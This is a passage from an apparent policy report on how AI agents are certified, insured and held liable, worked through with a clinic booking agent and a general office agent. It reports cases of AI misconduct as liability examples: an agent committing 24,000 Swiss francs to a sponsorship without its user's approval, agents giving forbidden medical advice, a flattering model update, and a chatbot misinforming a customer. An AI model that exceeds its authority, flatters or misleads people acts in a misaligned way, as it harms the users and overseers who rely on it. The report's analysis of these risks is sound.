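The European Commission's draft guidelines classify systems rather than certify them, but they are meant to stop providers from splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. The clinic's coordinator could well become high-risk once it ranked emergency patients, and the clinic might then take on the provider's duties for the combined system. The draft would have much less effect on linked agents that do a wide range of ordinary office work.

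Certifiers could treat each new connection as an added tool. The certificate would name the agents that may call the booking agent and the agents it may call, and any other connection would void it. Limits on credentials are also more reliable than refusals when agents are combined. The booking agent's scope statement lets another AI agent make a booking with a patient's one-time code, but that code gives access to only that patient's appointments, whoever uses it. A test showing that the agent refuses medical questions from patients gives much less assurance about how it will treat instructions from a coordinator.

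### Audits of whole companies

Some AI companies have agreed to a different kind of audit. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what they should check.

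The phrase "outside auditor" also doesn't specify how much the auditor will see. A company that promises only to hire one could choose an auditor who just reads its policies or one who examines its unreleased models. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage set up to develop standards for such audits. It uses assurance levels from limited to very high, and the higher levels require more access and a more comprehensive assessment.

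The clinic would learn almost nothing about its booking agent from a clean audit of the model's developer, because the developer controls neither the calendar credential nor the system prompt. The office agent's model comes from the same company, so the same audit would cover its developer too. But an auditor inside that company could check whether the model behind a version name has stayed the same, which the clinic's examiner can't do. The auditor could also check whether the developer warns customers before changing a model and keeps old versions running long enough for them to test the replacement. AIUC recommends that model providers notify customers of changes, and the January standards could require this.

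## Underwriting and pricing narrow and general agents

A certificate shows an insurer how an agent behaved in a test. To insure the agent, the insurer also has to decide which losses to cover, estimate what they will cost and charge enough to pay for them. At the end of 2026, few insurers have done this for AI agents, and insurers are adding exclusions faster than new cover.

### The market at the end of 2026

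Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from silent coverage, which applies only because the policy never mentions AI. Insurers have not charged for this risk, and they can't easily see which customers it comes from.

The Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, as Lyons explains in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026). Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them:

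- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for products and completed work.

These exclusions have spread quickly. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 4,078 state-level records of them by 31 July, up from zero in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. The records are filings with state regulators, not customers' policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to AI underwriters, points out that an insurer may file an exclusion without using it (Hinton, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026).

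Insurers can also cover AI losses explicitly. According to Trout and colleagues, some add AI cover to an existing policy, often with a smaller limit for AI losses than for other losses, while others sell separate policies, with limits of up to $50 million, for failures such as invented facts and data leaks. That limit would be ample for most clinics, but Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much.

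Cyber insurance policies usually require a security event such as unauthorised access. But if the office agent sends a confidential file to a stranger, there may be no attacker, and the agent may be using access that its employer deliberately gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their wording for such cases. Most are clarifying their cover instead of excluding AI. Beazley, for example, issued a "clarifying endorsement" on AI-related cyber attacks in September, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026).

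Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions, including one for losses that a single model causes at many companies. Some may also decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. A company's cyber policy could then cover losses from a hacked agent but not from an agent that makes an expensive mistake on its own.

### One definition for chatbots and agents

The standard exclusions treat any trained machine-learning system as generative AI if it has "the ability to create content or responses". Verisk, the parent company of the Insurance Services Office, based this definition on ones from government sources and US insurance regulators, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Trout and colleagues consider the definition workable for an exclusion, but note that it treats systems that only return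 content the same as agents that plan and act.

The definition also treats narrow and general agents alike, because it depends on what the underlying model can do. Even if the clinic limited its booking agent to a list of approved replies, the model would still be capable of writing anything. To escape the exclusion, the clinic would probably have to replace the agent with an ordinary booking form.

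CG 40 47 could remove more useful cover from the clinic than from the office agent's employer. The worst harm the booking agent is likely to cause is an injury to a patient, and bodily injury is a central part of general liability insurance. If the office agent leaks a contract, the loss is mostly financial, and a general liability policy often wouldn't cover that anyway. The clinic may also have malpractice insurance, but that policy may have its own AI exclusion.

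The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and insurers and customers will probably disagree about what those words cover. The insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusions may apply when AI is only one cause of a loss, or when a supplier used it. If the booking agent records the right date but a receptionist misreads it to the patient over the phone, the insurer could argue that the injury still arose out of the agent's work.

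Some insurers use broader wording. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a policy that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the customer's alleged use of generative AI, and advises customers to negotiate. Courts generally read exclusions narrowly, so they may limit such clauses, and an insurer may still have to defend a lawsuit that combines AI and other allegations (ProgramBusiness, *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*). John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, has warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

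### What cyber insurance taught underwriters

Cyber insurers first assessed customers with annual questionnaires. Trout and colleagues explain that the answers went out of date quickly and were often wrong, through misunderstanding or dishonesty. Over the past decade, insurers have relied more on software that scans a customer's systems from outside in minutes. Some now scan throughout the policy and warn customers about new weaknesses.

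An insurer can't rely on the same scans for the booking agent, because they might find an unpatched server but wouldn't show whether the agent gives medical advice. Kenneally reviewed 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them, or 92%. The finding depends on Kenneally's own classification and supports the product that Kenneally's company sells, but it is plausible because checking a user's identity or patching software doesn't stop an authorised agent from booking the wrong month.

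Trout and colleagues propose that model developers supply the missing information. A developer could report which model version a customer uses and which tools the customer's agent calls. It could also classify the agent's output in aggregate, so that an insurer would notice if a customer-support agent began giving more financial advice. This would help the insurer check that a narrow agent stays narrow. But the clinic would need to make sure the reports revealed nothing about individual patients, and the insurer would depend on the developer's classifier.

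Better monitoring may explain why some cyber insurers did much better than others. The usual measure is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer spends on claims. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the best quartile had an average loss ratio of 29% over about eight years. The gap between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged, and narrowed after insurers raised prices.

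Trout and colleagues conclude that selecting customers carefully, requiring security controls and giving advice all helped. They acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm by improving security, partly because insurance can encourage crime. For example, a gang may demand a larger ransom if it knows an insurer will pay. In reply, Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose over four years by about 70% among insured firms and by 250% across the economy.

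Neither set of figures settles the dispute. An insurer can lower its loss ratio without making any company safer, by charging more or turning away risky customers. The insured German firms may have had better security before they bought insurance. The objection about crime matters less for the booking agent, because most of its mistakes would not involve a criminal. But nobody has yet shown that insurers can make AI agents safer.

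### The questions an underwriter would ask

Trout and colleagues list the questions they think an underwriter should ask about an agent. The table gives answers to the main ones for the two examples.

| Question | Booking agent | Office agent | Which looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it deal with customers or staff? | Patients | Employees | Booking agent |
| Does it recommend actions or carry them out? | Carries them out | Carries them out | Neither |
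| How much do people oversee it? | Staff see only the messages it hands over | Employees can review much of its work | Booking agent |
| Does it work alone or with other agents? | Alone | Alone | Neither |
| What does it work with? | Text and one calendar | Text, files, websites and code | Office agent |
| How open-ended is the use? | Four calendar tasks | Anything an employee requests | Office agent |
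| How much does it transform its input? | Turns a request into a calendar entry | May turn one sentence into a contract or a program | Office agent |

Only one of these questions is directly about breadth, and the booking agent looks riskier on two of the others. An underwriter who gave every answer equal weight would find only a small difference between the agents.

Underwriters should also assess the people who manage an applicant's AI risk. Trout and colleagues suggest checking who is responsible for it, what powers that person has, and whether they can explain safeguards such as the rule of two. A clinic with an excellent agent may do badly on these checks because it may not employ anyone who could answer the questions. Its supplier could help, but can't tell the insurer how the clinic's own administrators use the calendar's settings.

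Trout and colleagues describe AI agents as inherently general-purpose, even when developers try to restrict their actions, which makes it harder to justify a discount for narrow agents. They would still charge less for stronger safeguards, and they distinguish designs such as CaMeL, which guarantee certain limits, from filters that an inventive attacker can bypass. An insurer could apply the same distinction to scope, giving a discount to an agent whose credential opens only one calendar and very little to an agent restricted only by a sentence in its system prompt.

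### A premium for each agent

Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a claim, probability is the chance of a claim for each unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. Their product is the expected annual loss. The system factor adjusts for the agent's design and safeguards, and the sector factor adjusts for the kind of business. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for the risk that one cause produces claims from many customers at once.

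The formula's lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which sells certification and insurance. A formula that rewards test results and safeguards would suit its business, though that doesn't make the formula wrong.

All the numbers below are invented. Both agents handle 600,000 requests a year and make a mistake in 1 of every 1,000, or 600 mistakes each. The 20% margin must also cover the insurer's running costs, because the formula has no separate term for them.

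| Term | Booking agent | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| Probability | 1 claim per 300,000 requests | 1 claim per 600,000 requests |
| Exposure | 600,000 requests | 600,000 requests |
| Expected loss before adjustments | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| System factor | 0.8, for enforced limits | 1.3, for broad tools |
| Sector factor | 1.5, for healthcare | 1.0 |
| Expected loss after adjustments | $24,000 | $104,000 |
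| Accumulation loading | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Profit margin | 20% | 20% |
| **Annual premium** | **$36,000** | **$156,000** |

The office agent costs more than four times as much to insure, mainly because its average claim is eight times as large. Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile this result is:

| Term changed | Booking agent | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A cancer clinic, where delays are more dangerous, raises the average claim to $100,000: **$360,000** | Blocking email to outsiders cuts the average claim to $20,000: **$39,000** |
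| Probability | A new model gives more medical advice, causing 3 claims a year: **$54,000** | Employees stop checking its work, causing 2 claims a year: **$312,000** |
| Exposure | The number of requests doubles: **$72,000** | The number of requests halves: **$78,000** |
| System factor | A wider credential raises the factor to 1.3: **$58,500** | Read-only access, except for 20 tested tasks, lowers it to 1.0: **$120,000** |

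At a cancer clinic, the narrow agent would cost more than twice as much to insure as the general one. An office agent that can't email outsiders would cost almost the same to insure as the original booking agent. An insurer that set prices by the labels "narrow" and "general" would badly misprice the agents in both cases.

The probability is the hardest term to estimate. Trout and colleagues suggest using performance tests until insurers have enough claims data. But an examiner would need about 900,000 tests without a claim-worthy failure to show that claims occur no more than once in 300,000 requests. A more practical test could measure how often the agent makes a mistake, but the insurer would have to guess what fraction of mistakes lead to claims. In the example, that fraction is 1 in 300 for the booking agent and 1 in 600 for the office agent, and no test of the software could confirm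 either figure.

The system factor can also count the same safeguard twice. If the examiner tested the booking agent with its approved replies switched on, the lower error rate already reflects them. Multiplying by 0.8 for them again would make the premium too low. The insurer should apply the factor only for features that the tests didn't measure, such as a daily cap on calendar changes.

### Whether narrow agents reduce correlated loss

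In a correlated loss, one cause harms many customers at once. Insurance normally works because only a few customers make claims in any year, and the others' premiums pay for those claims. But three companies supply more than 80% of the foundation models that businesses use, according to Trout and colleagues, so a fault in one model could affect thousands of customers at once. In 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company reversed it a week later.

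*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows why selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. Let *q* be the chance of a shared fault in a given period, *S* the average loss per customer when it happens, and *I* the average loss when it doesn't. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss falls towards *q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *I*)^2 but no further. This variance remains because a shared fault hits all the customers at once, so the insurer can't spread the risk across them as it can with independent losses.

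Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 booking agents and 1,000 office agents that all run on the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of receiving a faulty update. In a year with a faulty update, each booking agent makes 3,000 wrong changes, its daily maximum, before the clinic stops it. Each change costs $50 to correct, so the clinic loses $150,000. The office agents have no comparable cap, so assume each company using one loses $1 million.

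| | 1,000 booking agents | 1,000 office agents |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums for the year | $36 million | $156 million |
| Claims in an ordinary year | $24 million | $104 million |
| Claims in a bad year | $150 million | $1 billion |
| Bad-year claims as a multiple of premiums | 4.2 | 6.4 |

The booking agent's narrowness lowers *S*, the size of the loss, but has no effect on *q*, the chance of a shared fault. The insurer would still need more than four years' premiums to pay for one bad year. Even that estimate assumes somebody notices the fault within a day and no patient is hurt.

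The reduction also depends on the kind of limit. The daily cap still works after a bad model update because the calendar enforces it. The agents' refusals come from the model, so one bad update could make all 1,000 start giving medical advice on the same day.

Failures of narrow agents could even be more correlated than those of general ones in one respect. If 1,000 clinics buy the same booking agent, they all use it with the same instructions for the same tasks, so an error in how it reads dates would affect every clinic. Companies use a general office agent for many different purposes, so the same error might harm only some of them. Lyons gives an example from manufacturing, in which a badly calibrated vision system that does only one job passes a whole run of defective goods, and one error leads to thousands of identical claims.

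Trout and colleagues identify some protections: developers usually offer several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build on these models keep a backup from another developer. A backup helps during an outage, which is obvious to everyone, but much less when the main model keeps running and gives wrong answers, because the company has to notice the errors before it switches.

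For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. This would protect the insurer from the bad year in the table, but it could leave the clinic with very little cover. The model interprets every message the booking agent receives, so the insurer could blame it for most wrong bookings. Trout and colleagues accept that, without good logs, it is often impossible to tell a fault in the model from a mistake in the supplier's setup.

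The policy also needs to state whether a faulty update causes one claim or many. If the clinic's deductible is $1,000 per claim and the insurer treats 3,000 wrong changes, each causing a $50 loss, as separate claims, the clinic receives nothing. If the insurer treats them as one claim, the clinic receives $149,000. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to specify in advance what makes losses related.

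### Pricing from the record of what an agent did

Xu and colleagues propose setting prices for individual tasks instead of for whole products. Their method uses the trace, which is the log of every action the agent took, and works in four steps:

1. Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message or deleting.
2. It scores the action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it happens, and how clearly the logs could tie a loss to it. The first score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data scores zero.
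3. It combines the average score with the worst scores and converts the result into a probability of loss.
4. It estimates the likely claim from that probability, the value of the customer's exposed assets, and the policy's deductible and limit.

Fixed rules produce all the scores, without a language model as judge, so a customer can see why a task was expensive and dispute it.

In one example, an agent repairs a date-parsing program and then updates a company's live database. Six of its ten actions only read files and add nothing to the price. The database update raises the estimated probability of loss from about 6% to 23%. The expected loss is $6,453, and the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes is $18,327. The premium is 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50, or $12,324. The middle term pays for the capital the insurer must hold against a very bad result.

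The insurer can also use the trace to stop an action before it causes a loss. Under the method, a person should review an action only if the review is likely to save more than it costs. The booking agent's expected loss of $24,000 a year is only 4 cents per request, so paying a receptionist $2 to check each one would be wasteful. The office agent's average is about 17 cents per request, but if 1% of its requests account for $60,000 of the expected loss, each of those has an expected loss of $10 and is well worth a $2 check.

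Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. The average pricing error was $17,700 per task when every customer of a product paid the same price, and $569 when prices were based on traces. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, and financial customers received a subsidy of up to $55,000. In the simulation, low-risk customers then left, which raised the price for those who remained.

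They also used 1,000 real traces from coding agents. The method flagged 18.8% of tasks for review, and reviewing the actions it selected reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but flagged 51.3% of tasks.

These results are weaker than they look because the simulation created each trace by adding a little random noise to the true probability of failure it had assigned to the task. A method that reads the trace was therefore almost certain to do well. On 5,000 real coding traces, the risk score predicted failure only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

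The dollar figures for the real traces also came from the researchers' rules, because no insurer has published a history of claims against AI agents. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but could see the suggested answers while reviewing them. The expert fully endorsed the reasoning about losses in only 53.7% of cases, and at least partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues present the results as evidence about which policies work better, not as prices an insurer could charge.

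Accurate prices didn't keep the simulated insurer solvent. Adding a large charge for the worst outcomes raised its solvency rate from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

The most relevant result for narrow agents is a theorem about how many comparable past tasks the insurer needs before trace data are sure to improve on a single price for the product. That number grows with *d*, the number of features needed to describe a trace. An agent with a fixed role has a limited *d*, at most the number of features recorded per step times the maximum number of steps. With 10 features per step and 8 steps, the booking agent's *d* would be at most 80. The office agent's could reach 20,000 with 100 features per step and 200 steps, so the insurer might need 250 times as many past tasks, other things being equal.

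Xu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents are not insurable by themselves, and that insurers should cover only monitored agents with defined roles. The theorem gives conditions under which trace data will help, but it doesn't prove this conclusion because it doesn't rule out other ways of pricing. Insurers already cover employees who do open-ended work, using rough measures such as a company's size and profession.

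Their argument about contracts is stronger. Software could reduce the office agent's varied work to a few features, but the customer wouldn't know which activities the premium covered, and a claims adjuster couldn't explain why a task belonged in one price category rather than another. A scope statement solves this for the booking agent. The office agent's employer could solve part of it by insuring the agent's most common tasks separately.

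The method is particularly weak for the booking agent because it discounts losses from advice alone. If the agent told a patient to stop taking blood thinners, the log would show an ordinary message, and the calendar might not change.

### What an insurer could justify today

Without a claims history, an insurer can't say how much cheaper narrow agents are to insure, but it can still give a discount for limits that an examiner has confirmed and the calendar enforces. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. A 25% discount would reduce the booking agent's premium from $36,000 to $27,000, provided that the system factor didn't already account for the same limits.

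The clinic could lose its cover if the facts behind the discount turned out to be wrong. Suppose it told the insurer that the agent couldn't open patient records, but an administrator had already given the agent's credential access to them. The insurer might refuse a later claim because of the false statement. The clinic should check the settings itself before it signs the application, rather than rely on the supplier's brochure.

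A lower policy limit is easier to justify for the booking agent than for the office agent, because the booking agent's calendar errors have a known maximum. A limit of $500,000 would cover three full days of wrong changes, which would cost $450,000. But if a patient suffered a serious injury and won $2 million, the clinic would have to pay the remaining $1.5 million. The insurer could set a low limit for calendar errors and a higher one for injuries.

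A scope warranty is a promise in the policy that the agent will operate only within its scope statement. It gives the insurer clear grounds to refuse claims after somebody adds a tool or changes the model. Under a strict warranty, the insurer might also refuse claims unrelated to the breach. If an administrator gave the agent access to billing records and it later booked an appointment for the wrong month, the clinic could be uncovered even though the billing access played no part in the error. A fair warranty would be limited to what the clinic controls, such as the credential and the daily caps, and would apply only when the breach contributed to the loss.

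An exclusion for out-of-scope acts is the hardest to justify. Medical advice is outside the booking agent's scope, and no supplier can guarantee that a model will always refuse to give it, so the exclusion would remove cover for one of the failures that could hurt a patient most. If the clinic's general liability policy also contained CG 40 47, the clinic might not be covered by either policy. Insurers might want the exclusion because they set the price on the assumption that the agent would only book appointments. The insurer should exclude uses that the clinic deliberately added but still cover cases where the agent breaks its own rules.

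For the office agent, a scope warranty or an out-of-scope exclusion would restrict very little, because the agent's scope statement permits almost any task. An insurer could instead set separate limits for payments, deleted files and emails to outsiders, and require an employee's approval for each. The employer would then have no cover if the approval was missing from the log, even if the employee had given it.

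## Assigning liability when an agent acts outside its scope

Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is legally responsible for the harm. If the booking agent does something its scope statement forbids, an injured patient could sue the clinic, the software firm or the model's developer, and each would probably blame another. All three would cite the scope statement, but whether it helps them depends on the area of law, and courts have decided too few cases about agents for anyone to be sure of the outcome.

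### Negligence

*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that the default rule in the US is negligence, which requires proof of carelessness. Nobody can predict the exact sentence an agent will write, and *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) argues that this strains the usual legal test. But a scope statement makes it harder to claim that a failure was unforeseeable. For example, a software firm that lists medical advice among the forbidden tasks can hardly claim that it didn't expect patients to ask for it.

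Courts also ask how much care was reasonable. Under the Learned Hand test, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a check on the agent's replies costs $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 million injury from 2% to 0.2%. The check prevents an expected loss of 0.018 × $2 million, or $36,000 a year, so leaving it out is negligent.

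A narrow scope can therefore raise the standard of care, because strong precautions interfere less with a narrow agent's work. The booking agent works well enough with a fixed list of replies, but such a list would make the office agent useless, so the office agent's provider could easily justify not using one.

Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose the agent books a cancer patient's treatment two months late, and prompt treatment would have worked in 40% of such cases. Under the usual test, the patient gets nothing, because the delay probably made no difference. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, under which a court multiplies the total harm by the probability that the mistake caused it. If the harm is valued at $500,000, the patient would receive $200,000.

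Herbosch also argues that users should carry more responsibility the better they understand a system's risks. The patient has no information about these risks, but the clinic can demand test results before it buys the agent. If the clinic knew the agent sometimes gave medical advice, it would find it hard to blame only the software firm.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main liability rule for foundation models. Earlier scholars wrote mostly about narrow models, such as those in self-driving cars, and largely opposed a negligence rule. Ramakrishnan replies that the rule's flexibility suits models that can do almost anything, and that it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer and its customers.

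Ramakrishnan would also let a victim's case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. A scope statement would be good evidence of those expectations. If courts adopted this rule, a victim could more easily sue a provider whose agent gave medical advice after the provider had promised it never would.

### Forbidden acts and agency law

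Employers are often liable for acts by their employees that they had prohibited. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, an English case from 1862, a bus driver pulled across a rival's bus although the company had told its drivers not to obstruct other buses. The company was still liable because the driver was doing his job, even though he did it badly. An employer usually escapes liability when an employee abandons the job for purposes of their own, which lawyers call a frolic.

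A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI agent, even though an AI agent is not a legal person and so is neither an employee nor an agent in the legal sense. The clinic uses the booking agent to answer patients' messages, so an answer that contains forbidden advice looks more like the bus driver's bad driving than a frolic.

Under the related rule of apparent authority, an organisation is bound when its own conduct leads someone to reasonably believe that a representative may act for it. A limit in a scope statement that patients never see would not protect the clinic, but a prominent notice in the chat window might.

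*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an early chatbot case, supports the same conclusion. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but it linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had negligently misinformed its customer, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

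The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a company's website against another, so a disclaimer on a separate page might not help the clinic much. But the small-claims decision does not bind other courts. The chatbot also gave its wrong answer to a question it was meant to handle, so the tribunal did not have to decide who is liable when a chatbot answers a question it was supposed to refuse.

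### Product liability in the United States

Under American product liability law, as Herbosch explains, strict liability applies to manufacturing defects, such as a faulty sensor. But most bad AI output comes from training, which courts usually treat as part of the design. The victim of a design defect generally has to show that the maker could reasonably have made the product safer.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for it. This would do little to help a patient who acts on the booking agent's medical advice, because the model may have been trained well on medicine and the fault may lie with whoever failed to restrict the agent to booking.

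Makers also have a duty to warn users about risks, and a stated scope helps the provider most with this duty. If the software firm tells the clinic that the agent's refusals sometimes fail, the clinic can add a check on replies or decide not to buy. Herbosch notes that warnings work less well for complex systems, because makers struggle to explain the risks fully.

American courts have only begun to decide whether AI systems are products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas or expressions within it. A lawyer could argue that the booking agent's medical advice resulted from a defect in the app, or that it was an idea or expression within it.

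According to Yao, California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy alone as a defence. Neither the software firm nor the clinic could avoid liability just by saying that the agent acted by itself, but the law does not settle how they should divide the cost.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European victims will soon find it easier to claim compensation. For products that reach the market or go into use from 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The explanatory recitals in the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) confirm that software is a product even when customers use it through the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system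 counts as its manufacturer.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and damage to data that isn't used for work at all. It does not cover financial loss alone, privacy violations or discrimination. A heart patient could claim if a wrong booking made their condition worse, but not if it only lost them a day's pay. The directive also doesn't cover most of the office agent's likely harms, such as leaking a contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same distinction, and reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by an AI agent.

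A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts will consider how the maker presents the product, who uses it, and what uses are foreseeable, including some misuse. A scope statement may form part of that presentation, but a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Patients predictably ask booking services about their medicines, so the software firm can't avoid liability by telling them not to. It also can't exclude an injured patient's claim by contract.

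The recitals exclude "information" from the definition of a product and give media files and e-books as examples. The courts have yet to decide whether this exclusion covers an agent's medical advice. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product when its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A software firm could argue that the booking agent's advice is also just information. The better view is probably that an agent is software that produces harmful output as it runs, unlike a newspaper that carries somebody's column.

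Patients can rarely inspect an agent, so the directive eases the burden of proof. A court must presume a defect, unless the manufacturer disproves it, in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after the patient has presented a plausible case.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. This includes a missing log if the law requires one.
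- The product obviously malfunctions during foreseeable use.
- Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

A court can also presume the causal link when the harm is typical of the defect or when the link is excessively difficult to prove. The patient does not have to explain how the AI system works.

Updates extend the software firm's responsibility. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from software under its control, including updates, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after the start date may also bring an older agent under the directive.

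The model's developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component, and an injured patient could recover the whole loss from either the developer or the software firm. But the developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. While a general model that can discuss medicines is not obviously defective, a booking agent that lets it do so may be, and the software firm alone would then be liable.

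Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. It would probably fail here, because Weissman and colleagues showed in 2025 that prompts did not reliably stop models from giving medical advice.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Each country has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) reported in September that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that 12 other countries had drafts. They found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany passed its law in October, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also implement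 the directive.

A patient generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until a country writes the directive into its own law, patients there may therefore have to rely on the old law, which does not expressly cover software.

The new laws will also differ slightly. Lanphear and colleagues note that the Finnish and Swedish proposals drop the word "excessive" from the rule about difficulties of proof, which could make the rule easier for patients to use. Finland will also continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

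The directive deals mainly with manufacturers and other product suppliers. A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped victims who had to prove fault, as a patient suing the clinic normally would. As Herbosch describes it, courts could have presumed the causal link once a victim had shown fault and harm. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Politicians are now arguing about whether to revive it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. That reply does not address liability, because the AI Act sets safety duties but does not compensate anyone. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir,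 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that some members also see gaps in protection when AI companies' experiments cause harm.

### Finding where the agent left its scope

Yao proposes using the agent's log to divide responsibility. A court would examine the harmful step, not the whole incident, and ask four questions:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of logged steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
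- Was the act within the agent's declared scope and permissions?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or legally binding?

In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao treats the sponsorship as an unauthorised way of pursuing an authorised aim, because the agent's steps connect to the man's goal. The man chose the result but not the method, much like someone who hires an independent contractor. Liability would therefore shift towards the companies that let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or confirmation, unless he had knowingly given it that power.

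Yao calls an act a frolic if no chain of steps connects it to the user's goal. The user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for designing an agent that could depart from its task. Under the old doctrine, a frolic normally relieves the employer of liability, but under Yao's proposal it would increase the developer's liability.

The framework gives the scope statement a clear use as the standard for the third question. It works less well when a patient asks the booking agent for medical advice, because the agent's answer follows directly from the request and so is not a frolic. Yao has separate rules for people who follow an AI system's advice, but designed them with professionals in mind, such as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. A patient can't check a dose the way a lawyer can look up a citation.

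The framework also depends on complete and accurate logs, which the software firm usually controls. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or selective. This is sensible but helps only if somebody notices the omission.

### What self-driving cars suggest

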